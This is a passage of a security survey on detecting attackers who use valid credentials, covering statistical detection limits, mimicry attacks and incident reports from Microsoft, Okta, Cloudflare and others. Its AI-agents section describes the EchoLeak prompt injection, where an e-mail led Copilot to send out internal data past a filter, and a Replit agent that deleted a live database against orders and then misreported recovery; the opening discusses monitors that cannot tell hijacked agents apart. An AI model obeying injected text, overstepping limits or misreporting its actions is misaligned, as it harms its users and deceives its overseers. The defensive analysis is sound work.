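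*The Agent Knew* (2026) considers two situations that are identical until a decisive fact appears, such as whether the user has authorised an action. Until then, the agent reads the same material in both, and the model computes the same things from it. A monitor that relies on this material, even one with full access to the agent's internal workings, can therefore do no better than chance at telling the two situations apart. The proposed remedy is a separate check that fetches the missing fact before the agent acts. In the CV example, the software could ask the officer whether she wanted the salaries sent to that address, which would work if she read the question carefully.

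### The detection bound

Intruders rarely reproduce a victim's behaviour exactly, so a detector can look for small differences, but probability theory limits how much these differences can help. Let L be the distribution of a legitimate subject's behaviour, as recorded by the system, and M the distribution for a malicious subject. The total variation distance between L and M is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when an observer can always tell them apart.

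A detector raises an alarm for some set of observations. Its false positive rate is the probability of that set under L, and its true positive rate is the probability of the same set under M. The gap between the two rates is therefore one of the differences over which the distance takes the maximum, which gives

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.05 and an organisation accepts false alarms on 1% of legitimate sessions, its detector can catch at most 6% of malicious ones. More training data or computing power cannot raise this limit. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a paper on finding hidden patterns in random networks, gives the standard result that the lowest achievable sum of the miss and false alarm rates equals 1 minus the distance. A detector can therefore reach the bound, but perhaps only at a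 false alarm rate that nobody would accept.

How different an intruder looks from a legitimate user depends on what the system records. An intruder and a clerk may open a similar number of records but in a quite different order. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives an example from a related problem, programs that stop working when their environment changes. The programs' own checks missed many of the failures, but the researchers caught most of these by adding checks on 32 relations in the execution records, even when they chose the relations at random. However, nobody was trying to hide those failures, and an intruder may adapt to whatever the organisation measures.

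There is also some doubt about what L should be. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) discusses the same bound for software that tries to recognise machine-written essays, and criticises earlier work for assuming a single known distribution of human writing. An agency has a similar problem with its clerks. One handles recruitment, another handles retirements, and a third is new and has no history. A detector that allows for all of them has to tolerate a wide range of behaviour, which an intruder can also use.

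### Mimicry

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied attacks in which an intruder deliberately arranges harmful actions into a sequence that the detector accepts as normal. The detectors they examined watch the requests a program makes to its operating system and compare short sequences of these requests with a database of normal ones. Wagner and Soto modified an existing attack that one such detector would have caught so that it passed unnoticed.

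In terms of the bound, mimicry is an attempt to bring M closer to L. Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows how the detector works and can roughly predict its database, because the same software behaves similarly on different machines. A clerk's habits are harder to predict from outside, but an intruder who controls her account may be able to read her recent activity and copy it.

Wagner and Soto find that an attacker who waits for a safe moment is still limited by how precise the model of normal behaviour is, because the model must at some point accept the harmful sequence. The attacker can do almost anything under a loose model but may have to give up part of the plan under a precise one. Wagner and Soto accept that these detectors would miss an attacker who makes no requests to the operating system, but add that such an attacker appears able to do only limited harm to the rest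 of the system.

### Forty days below the threshold

In the personnel example by Rose and colleagues, opening more than 100 records a day triggers an alert. The employee opens 20 to 30 herself, so an intruder who shares her account can open another 70 to 80 without triggering it. Over 40 working days, that is 2,800 to 3,200 records, if each day's records are new. A dishonest employee who does nothing else all day can open 100 a day, or 4,000 over the same period.

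A lower threshold reduces these totals but flags more honest clerks on busy days. NIST gives no figures for how often such days occur, so the last column of the table assumes that each of the agency's 400 clerks exceeds 100 records on one day in 4,000, 50 records on one day in 400, and 30 records on one day in 40.

| Alert above | Most an intruder can take beside the clerk in 40 days | Most a dishonest clerk can open in 40 days | False alerts a day |
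|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 2,800 to 3,200 | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| 50 records | 800 to 1,200 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 30 records | 0 to 400 | 1,200 | 10 |

At the lowest threshold, the agency investigates ten honest clerks every day, and the intruder can still get up to 400 records. The threshold affects the dishonest clerk even less, because copying the records she opens for her work doesn't change her daily count.

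An alert on the total over many days works considerably better than a crude daily threshold. Suppose a clerk's daily record count averages 25 with a standard deviation of 3, and each day is independent of the others. Her 40-day total then averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 19. An intruder who takes five extra records a day raises the daily average to 30, which would often set off an alert at 30 records but is far below a threshold of 50 or 100. Over 40 days, the intruder adds 200 records, more than ten standard deviations, so an alert on the total would almost certainly fire. Real workloads are less regular, and a recruitment round could add 200 records for legitimate reasons.

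The theory also bounds how fast such evidence can build up. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses the standard rule that the distance over several independent observations is at most the sum of the distances for each. If one day of an intruder's behaviour differs from a clerk's by 0.01, 40 independent days differ by at most 0.40. A detector with a 1% false positive rate over those 40 days could therefore catch at most 41% of such intruders.

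In the defender's favour, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that any fixed difference, however small, becomes detectable with enough independent samples. For a daily distance δ, the distance over n days is at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2), so a daily distance of 0.3 guarantees at least 0.67 after 40 days. The number of days needed grows roughly as 1/δ², so a daily distance of 0.01 requires roughly 10,000 days. If the distance is exactly zero, as with the clerk who copies only what she opens for work, observing her for longer does not help.

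### Why most alerts are false

A detector can separate malicious sessions from legitimate ones well and still produce mostly false alerts, because malicious sessions are rare. Axelsson makes this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions. The same argument applies to a large organisation with a million sessions a day, ten of them malicious. If its detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, it will produce about 10,000 false alerts a day and only about ten true ones.

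- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day.
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 a day.

Only about one alert in a thousand is a true positive. At five minutes each, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to review one day's alerts.

By Bayes' theorem, the share of alerts that are true is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are malicious, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. Half the alerts are true when pt = (1 − p)f, so f = pt / (1 − p). With p at 10 in a million and t at 0.99, f is about 0.0000099, or roughly 1 in 100,000. For nine alerts in ten to be true, f would have to fall to about 1 in 900,000. Raising t from 0.99 to a perfect 1 would barely change either figure, so an organisation in this position gains far more from fewer false alarms than from better detection.

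Axelsson reaches the same order of magnitude with his own numbers. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alerts are true if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. He assumed that a security officer could tolerate at most half of all alerts being false. He thought even this limit was generous, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time. No one had done such experiments in computer security at the time. He also assumed the intrusion rate, which he considered reasonable but could not verify.

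Together, the two results make detection difficult. A detector that catches 70% of malicious sessions at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.69999 between legitimate and malicious behaviour within a single session. That is a large difference, and a careful intruder tries to avoid creating one.

### Whether intruders must eventually give themselves away

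Defenders of behavioural monitoring can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an intruder wants something the legitimate user does not and must at some point act to get it. Axelsson partly accepts this for stolen accounts. His calculation assumes that an attack affects only a few log records, but he concedes that someone using another person's identity might affect considerably more.

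Longer observation can overcome the base-rate problem under favourable conditions. Suppose the 1% detector examines one session a day for each account, and the organisation investigates only accounts with at least six flagged sessions in 40 days. If the errors are independent, an honest account reaches six flags about once in 350,000 such periods. An intruder whose sessions are flagged only 30% of the time has a more than 99% chance of reaching six. However, the intruder's sixth flag comes after 20 days on average, by which time an intruder who takes 70 records a day has taken 1,400.

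This result depends largely on the errors being independent. A clerk with an unusual job may trigger the same false alarm every day and reach six flags in a little over a week. Axelsson also notes that an attacker may gradually teach a self-learning system to treat the illegitimate activity as normal, in which case the evidence fades instead of accumulating.

The reply is probably right when the intruder wants something outside the user's job, the system records the actions that lead there, and the harm takes long enough for somebody to respond. A thief using a personnel clerk's account to reach the payroll system has to try to open it, and that attempt departs from the clerk's usual behaviour, however well the thief imitates the clerk in other ways. A thief who wants the whole personnel database within a few days also has to depart from that behaviour.

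Detection from access logs is much weaker when the permitted action is itself the goal. A private investigator who pays a clerk to look up one address needs only one query, of a kind the clerk makes every day. A hijacked agent may need only one e-mail. The access log may then show no difference between an honest act and a dishonest one. Cynthia Whitehead's logins and permitted entries did not reveal her fraud at Randstad, but a call to the clients could have done so in an afternoon.

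## Incident reports: harm done with valid credentials

In the best-documented recent cases, most intruders behaved differently from the legitimate user. They used unfamiliar software, connected from places where the user had never logged in, or exported years of records in minutes. Some organisations were recording these signs and acted on them, while others learned of the theft from a supplier or from the thieves. In theory, a more careful intruder could imitate a user so closely that no one could tell the two apart from the logs.

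### Storm-0558: forged tokens at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the cloud e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which links the group to the Chinese government. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

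Storm-0558 held a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's identity system uses to mark a token as genuine, so it could make its own tokens for any account. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. The group never had to log in, so it needed no password or second factor. In NIST's terms, the group could do the policy administrator's job of issuing credentials without any decision from the policy engine.

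The State Department's security staff noticed first, when they saw anomalies in access to the mail system on 15 June. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of access to mailbox items, from which the staff had listed every application that touched the department's mailboxes and learned how each one normally behaved. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The staff rated the alert as moderate but investigated anyway, and by 19 June they had established that an intruder was reading six accounts. Some belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

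This success depended on what the log recorded. Storm-0558 sometimes worked through servers near its targets, probably to blend in, so an alert based on location might have missed it. The department's rules were based instead on which application was opening the mail. CISA later imitated the intrusion and concluded that the group could not have kept its activity out of that log.

Most of the victims did not have the log, because Microsoft sold it as part of a premium licence. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached, more than two weeks after the group first opened the department's mail. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging, which could not show earlier activity. The licence alone would not have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and it considered such work difficult for smaller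 ones.

After the alert, Microsoft first assumed, wrongly, that the group had stolen credentials or compromised devices. On that advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices. On 26 June, Microsoft realised that the tokens were signed with a key that should no longer have been in use.

Several controls could have changed the outcome. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped entirely in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage. If it had continued, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. Checking tokens correctly would have kept the group out of every business and government mailbox. A database of issued tokens, which Google uses where it can, would have exposed tokens that Microsoft had never issued. The Board also recommends binding tokens to a particular session or request. This mainly protects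 against the use of copied tokens. A group that could sign its own tokens might have been able to bind them to its own machines.

Microsoft would have had to apply all of these controls, not the victims. A government department can follow every tenet of Zero Trust in its own systems and still depend on a supplier to decide which tokens are genuine. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

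### Okta's support system

Okta sells login services that let a customer's staff sign in once and then open many applications. Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), describes in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* how an intruder reached files belonging to 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023.

The intruder used two kinds of credential in turn. The first was the username and password of a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's password was saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or a personal device. The service account had permission to view and update support cases, so the support system let the intruder do both.

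Customers who need technical help may send Okta a recording of their browser's traffic, which can include a live session token. An intruder found such tokens in some of the files attached to Okta's support cases and used them to take over sessions at five customers.

One of the five, the security company BeyondTrust (2023), published the results of each check. Its administrator had logged in with a phishing-resistant method and then uploaded a recording. Within 30 minutes, someone used the administrator's token from an IP address in Malaysia, and Okta accepted the session. The intruder could not open the administrator's console, which BeyondTrust restricted to managed devices, or the main dashboard, which required a second factor. But Okta's API accepted the same token without applying the device rule, and the intruder created a new account through the API. BeyondTrust's staff disabled the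 account before the intruder could use it.

The session stood out because the administrator appeared to be active in a place where he or she had never logged in. BeyondTrust sells the tool it credits with the detection, so its account of how well the tool performed calls for some caution. The device rule is more persuasive evidence because it blocked the intruder before anyone had to notice an alert. It also shows that a device check protects only the routes where an organisation can apply it.

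Okta was slower to understand what had happened. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 1Password accepted assurances about Okta's systems and turned its investigation to the employee who had uploaded the recording. BeyondTrust reported its own incident on 2 October and kept insisting that Okta was the source.

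For 14 days, Okta's investigators overlooked the downloads in their logs. They searched for the type of log entry created when someone opens a file from within a support case, but the intruder had opened files from a general list, which created a different type. Bradbury writes that Okta found these entries only after BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious IP address on 13 October. Cloudflare, a network services company and another of the five victims, detected the misuse of two employees' accounts more than 24 hours before Okta notified it.

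Okta has since blocked personal Google profiles on its laptops and released a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes. That feature would probably have stopped the session at BeyondTrust. Deleting the token from the recording before uploading it would have been simpler and worked wherever the intruder connected from.

### Cloudflare and four forgotten credentials

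Cloudflare also sells Zero Trust products and uses them itself. Its account of what followed the Okta breach lists both the controls that blocked the intruder and those that failed, which victims rarely do. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company failed to replace four of the credentials exposed through Okta because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

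On 15 November 2023, an intruder used one of the four credentials to pass Cloudflare's gateway and another to enter its internal wiki and bug tracker. Over the next week the intruder opened 202 of the company's 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of its two million tickets, then viewed 120 of its 11,904 code repositories. Cloudflare treated 76 of them as stolen. The intruder also tried and failed to get into the company's Okta login, its customer dashboard and a server in a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in service.

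An automated alert exposed the intruder on 23 November, two minutes after a service account was added to an administrators' group. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert. In the eight days before the alert, the intruder had read wiki pages and searched for words such as "secret" and "token" without prompting a response. Those searches seem odd for an account that belonged to a project-management application, though a person might plausibly make them. The intruder also read only a tiny fraction of the wiki, so an alert based on volume might well have missed the activity.

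Prince and colleagues compare Zero Trust to the bulkheads that keep a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest. The evidence supports the comparison, and the outside investigators that Cloudflare hired found no activity that the company had missed. However, Zero Trust did little to limit what the intruder could do inside the systems that the credentials opened, especially as one service account had administrator rights over the bug tracker. Replacing all the exposed credentials beforehand would have prevented the intrusion by this route, and Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials afterwards.

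### Salesloft Drift: one theft with two outcomes

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, which stores their customer records, using OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without a person logging in each time. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that a group used stolen Drift tokens to export data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The group then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. It did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce, and because it had the tokens, it did not need to trick the chatbot.

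Salesforce received valid tokens from an application that each customer had approved. Cloudflare (2025), again one of the victims, published a timeline. The intruder entered on 12 August, spent several days counting records and learning how Cloudflare handled support cases, and on 17 August copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. The intruder then deleted the export job, but investigators reconstructed it from other logs. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, because customers sometimes paste tokens into support requests.

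Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known theft. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim.

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares two of the more than 700 Drift customers that the group targeted. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but planned to keep the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still relied on it. The group used the token to take customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler first heard of the problem from Salesforce, a week after the thefts ended.

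The group also had a token for Okta's Salesforce account, but Okta had set the account to accept connections only from listed internet addresses. The group's attempts to connect came from other addresses and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach.

Of these cases, this is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same group tried the same kind of token on two companies in the same month. It is evidence that address limits work against a thief who makes one attempt and moves on. Bradbury told CyberScoop that the attackers "were not persistent" and probably relied on a single script. The attackers had already broken into Drift's cloud environment, so a more patient group might have tried to send its requests from there, possibly from an approved address.

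Okta's limit on IP addresses was compatible with Zero Trust because a request from an allowed address still needed a valid token. Such limits take a lot of work to set up. Okta wants them on all its cloud applications but finds that many suppliers don't offer them.

Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage where the token worked. Cloudflare's token gave access to the text of every support case, which a chatbot that passes on enquiries probably did not need. Zscaler could have avoided its loss by cancelling the token in July. In late October 2025, attackers stole tokens in a similar way from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again escaped harm.

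### Snowflake: a case for the basics

The attackers who stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that hosts large databases, needed only usernames and passwords to enter the affected accounts, so they did not have to get around a strong login. SecurityWeek reports that the attacks began on 14 April 2024 and that Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions, traced every incident it handled to customers' stolen credentials. Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems.

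The attackers had got most of the passwords from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved credentials from infected machines. Some infections dated back to 2020. TechTarget quotes Mandiant's finding that credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had been exposed before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* lists missing multifactor authentication first among the reasons the attackers succeeded.

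According to CyberInsider, the case came to light after the theft, when Mandiant analysed database records stolen from a Snowflake customer. CyberInsider puts the number of affected customers at 165.

A second factor at login would probably have stopped most of these thefts, and changing the passwords would have made the old ones useless. Neither measure would have helped against the replayed tokens at BeyondTrust or the forged tokens at Microsoft.

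### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that hackers bribed customer service workers outside the United States for data on customers of Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, and demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase estimated that the incident could cost it up to $400 million. White, who writes a newsletter about the industry, quotes a filing to the US financial regulator in which Coinbase admits that the workers took the data from systems they were allowed to use for their jobs. The hackers therefore did not need to steal a login, and authentication and authorisation both worked as intended.

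Coinbase's statements describe the discovery in two ways. Its notice to the State of Maine dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and the discovery to 11 May 2025, a gap of 136 days. A copy of the regulatory filing hosted by Thrunt shows that an e-mail demanding money arrived on 11 May. The *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, says that Coinbase's own monitoring detected a small number of workers accessing information improperly.

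Both accounts can be true, since Coinbase had apparently caught individual workers in the months before it learned the scale of the scheme from the e-mail. Monitoring can thus identify a dishonest employee without revealing that somebody is paying several of them, and it cannot recover data that has already left the organisation.

The stolen information could not open customers' accounts by itself, but it helped criminals pose as Coinbase staff (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also quotes an unnamed source who said that the same hackers had targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully. Customers have sued one such company, TaskUs, which denies the claims. White mentions reports that the support workers earned less than $5,000 a year, so the bribes may have been cheap compared with the ransom.

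Coinbase could have reduced the loss by letting a worker open a customer's record only while that customer had a request open, and by hiding identity details the request did not require. The theft would still have continued, but slowly instead of in bulk.

### AI agents: a demonstrated flaw and an accident

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's e-mail and documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail while answering one of the employee's questions, Copilot could send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers that had used it.

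Copilot read the documents with the employee's own access, so the attack needed no stolen credential. Copilot was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, like the agent that obeys a line in a CV. Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions was supposed to catch such e-mails, but the researchers got past it. Preventing Copilot from sending data out after it had read both an outsider's text and internal files would have been more reliable, but would have made it less useful. EchoLeak is strong evidence that this kind of attack was possible in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often anyone has carried one out.

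The second case had no attacker. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people program by describing what they want. The agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no further changes, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

The agent had valid access to the database, and the database allowed its command. Lemkin's order to stop existed only as text in the conversation, and no enforcement point ensured that the agent would follow it. Lemkin discovered the loss almost at once because he was working with the agent and it acknowledged the deletion when he asked.

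Replit's chief executive apologised and announced an automatic separation between the development database an agent uses and the live one. This separation is an ordinary application of least privilege, and it would have prevented the loss whatever the reason for the agent's mistake. Requiring a person's approval before any deletion would probably have worked too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them broader permission than anyone had intended.

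### The cases compared

The table's last column gives the control most likely to have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. Some of these judgements come from the reports, and others are inferences from what happened.

| Case | Credential held | Checks that passed | What exposed the misuse | Control that would have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | A signing key, used to forge tokens | Token signature | A customer's alert on which applications opened its mail | Retiring old keys; checking that the provider had issued the token |
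| Okta's support system, 2023 | A service account's password | Login and permission to view cases | Customers' reports and an address that one of them supplied | Keeping work passwords out of personal accounts; removing tokens from files |
| BeyondTrust, 2023 | An administrator's session token | Session check on the programming interface | Activity with no matching login | The device rule, applied to every route |
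| Cloudflare, November 2023 | A service token and three service accounts | Gateway and application logins | An alert on a new member of an administrators' group | Replacing every exposed credential |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens that connected two applications | Token validity and the application's permissions | Warnings from suppliers, after the theft | Limits on where a token works; narrower permissions |
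| Snowflake, 2024 | Usernames and passwords | Password check, with no second factor | Stolen records that investigators analysed | Multifactor authentication |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Support workers' own accounts | All of them | Monitoring in part, then a ransom demand | Access tied to open customer requests |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | A user's access, delegated to an assistant | All access checks, and a filter for malicious text | Researchers who looked for the flaw | Blocking outgoing data after the assistant reads outside text |
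| Replit, 2025 | An agent's access to a live database | All of them | The user, almost immediately | A separate database for development |

Stronger authentication at login would have been decisive only in the Snowflake case. It might also have helped at Okta, where the intruder got into a service account with a password, though the software that uses such accounts often can't supply a second factor. In the other cases, the intruder either came in after the login or was a person or program the login was supposed to admit.

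Service accounts and connections between applications appear in three of the cases, and they have weaknesses that are less common in staff accounts. No holiday or job change prompts anyone to review them, and both Cloudflare and Zscaler lost data through credentials they thought they no longer used. But their behaviour should be more regular than a person's, which should make misuse easier to notice. The State Department's alert relied on this regularity, using a baseline of how each application normally used the mail system.

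Many of the useful controls are also ordinary, such as retiring an old key, cancelling an unused token or keeping a test database separate. Zero Trust's principles already imply most of them, so a defender of Zero Trust can reasonably count these incidents as failures to apply it. That defence is weaker for Coinbase and EchoLeak, where the work required the access and the remaining options would have slowed the work or made the product less useful.

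### What incident reports leave out

Organisations rarely publish reports of attacks that their controls stopped. Okta described its blocked token only because the Drift thefts had become news and customers were asking about them. If address limits or device rules block many stolen tokens, almost none of those cases will appear in a collection like this one, and Zero Trust will look less effective than it is.

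Undetected attacks are missing too, which biases the picture in the other direction. The thieves at Coinbase announced themselves to get paid, and Snowflake's data turned up outside the company, but a spy has no reason to make contact or let stolen data surface. Storm-0558 chose few targets and might have read mail for much longer without one department's custom alert. Microsoft gave 15 May as the starting date, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days.

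Victims seldom say how complete their Zero Trust controls were. Cloudflare names several systems that its intruder tried and failed to access, and BeyondTrust describes the rules on its administrator accounts, but neither publishes anything like a rating against CISA's model. For most of the Snowflake and Drift victims, even less is public. Nobody can therefore determine from these cases whether organisations with more mature controls suffer fewer intrusions or smaller losses.

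Companies with something to sell also wrote many of these reports. Okta recommends an industry standard that it helped to start, and BeyondTrust's account includes an offer of a free trial. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no product to sell and interviewed 20 organisations, so its findings deserve more weight. Still, its claim that a control would have stopped Storm-0558 is a judgement about what a capable group would have done once blocked. The group started phishing for the same mailboxes almost as soon as Microsoft cancelled its key.

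## Breach statistics, surveys and audits

Victims publish too few incident reports to show how often intruders use valid credentials. Two annual studies pool many more cases. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Its data came from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, law enforcement agencies and cyber insurance brokers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant in 2025.

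Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Mandiant counts the intrusions it investigated. The two samples overlap, but neither is a random selection of attacks.

### How often intruders start with a valid login

Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of the breaches Verizon studied, down from 22% a year earlier. Attackers exploited software flaws in 31%, up from 20%. These shares exclude breaches that employees caused through error or misuse. Part of the fall in credential abuse occurred because Verizon now tracks pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker talks a victim into helping, often by phone, and some of these cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the previous year's categories, the share would have been 16%.

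Mandiant's figure is lower still. SecurityWeek reports that stolen credentials were the way in for 9% of its cases.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (e-mail only) |
| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Access left by an earlier intrusion | No separate headline figure | 10% |

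The categories explain much of the difference. An intruder who phones a help desk and gets a password reset ends up with a valid login, but both companies count the phone call as the first step. Mandiant also has a category for intruders who take over access from an earlier attacker, who may have used a stolen password. Phishing, live deception and stolen credentials add up to about 35% for Verizon and 26% for Mandiant, or 36% if Mandiant's category for taken-over access is included. Some of those attacks delivered malicious software instead of capturing a login, so these totals probably overestimate how many intruders began with valid credentials.

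How a breach begins matters less to a Zero Trust designer than what happens later, because an enforcement point has to judge every request. Verizon finds credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that begin with it. An intruder who enters through a software flaw often steals passwords inside the network and uses them to pose as a legitimate user.

Comparisons between years need some caution because Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on public extortion campaigns. It acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples are available. One campaign against a single software flaw can add many victims at once, so the share of breaches that start with credentials could fall while their number rises. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, covers chance variation in sampling but not this kind of bias.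 Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) also shows variation by industry, with credential abuse making up 8% of first steps in education and 15% in finance.

None of these headline categories separates stolen session tokens from stolen passwords. Kutscher describes attackers who harvest long-lived OAuth tokens and session cookies, then use them to enter the systems of a software supplier's customers, but he does not say what share of breaches these attacks account for. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up from 30%. This figure is a poor substitute because it includes every breach that began with a flaw in a supplier's product, as well as thefts like the one through Salesloft Drift.

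Valid logins are easy to buy. In the offers that Verizon examined, brokers typically charged about $700 for access through an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. Verizon also compared ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials. Among victims with a leak, half had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. This doesn't show that the leaks led to the attacks, because leaks are common enough that the timing could be chance. The small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, which, if spread evenly, would put nearly two in any 95-day period.

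### How long intruders stay, and who finds them

Dwell time is the number of days an attacker is present before anyone detects the intrusion. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups.

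The longer an intruder stays below an alert threshold, the more records they can take. At the 70 extra records per working day in the personnel example, an intruder would take 700 records in 14 calendar days and about 6,100 in 122. But a thief who wants one large export may finish long before the median dwell time, as the Drift intruder did at Cloudflare in just over three minutes.

Mandiant reports that organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in 14%. According to Help Net Security, intrusions went undetected for a median of about nine days when the organisation found them itself and 25 days when an outsider reported them. The median for intrusions reported by outsiders was 11 days a year earlier.

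Ransomware affects these shares because the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations, and in 44% of those cases the attackers were the first to tell the victim. If all the percentages use the same base, organisations found about 54% of the non-ransomware intrusions themselves, outsiders reported 37%, and the attackers revealed just under 10%.

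Like incident reports, these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so better detection can raise the median dwell time by exposing old ones. Missing logs may lower it, because an investigator who cannot see the start of an intrusion may date it too late, as may have happened with Storm-0558. Kutscher reports dwell times of nearly 400 days for the BRICKSTORM backdoor, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

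A fast intruder leaves little time for periodic checks. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed the access to another. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Damage may come later than the handover, however. The first group now often installs the second group's software itself, and in one case described by Help Net Security, about 70 minutes passed before the second group began working in the system. An hourly check might have been in time in that case, but it would miss an export that took three minutes.

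Intruders also seem to be moving towards tools whose use resembles ordinary work. Verizon reports that the use of legitimate remote management software grew by 240% in the more complex intrusions it studied, while the use of backdoors and similar control software fell by 27%. Help Net Security reports a comparable change in Mandiant's investigations, where Beacon, a program that intruders use to control machines remotely, fell from more than a quarter of cases in 2021 to 2% in 2025. These changes are consistent with the mimicry that Wagner and Soto described, although administrators' software may still stand out if it runs at an unusual hour or on the wrong machine.

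### Insiders in the figures

Verizon attributes 766 breaches, about 3% of its total, to people who misused access they legitimately held. The share was nearly 8% in the 2024 edition. Verizon says the drop is partly due to which organisations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders. The ransomware and extortion cases added to the dataset would also lower the share, even if the number of insider breaches stayed the same.

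Convenience was a motive in 60% of these insiders' breaches, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work at home. Money was a motive in 33%. If the cases with known motives are typical, insiders who wanted money account for about 1% of all the breaches.

A Cybersecurity Insiders survey that Gambo and Almulhem cite found that insider attacks affected 34% of firms and rose by more than 47% between 2022 and 2024. This does not necessarily conflict with Verizon's figure, which is a share of breaches rather than of firms. A firm that suffered one insider attack and thirty other breaches would still count towards the 34%. Firms may also report an "attack" in a survey that would not meet Verizon's definition of a breach.

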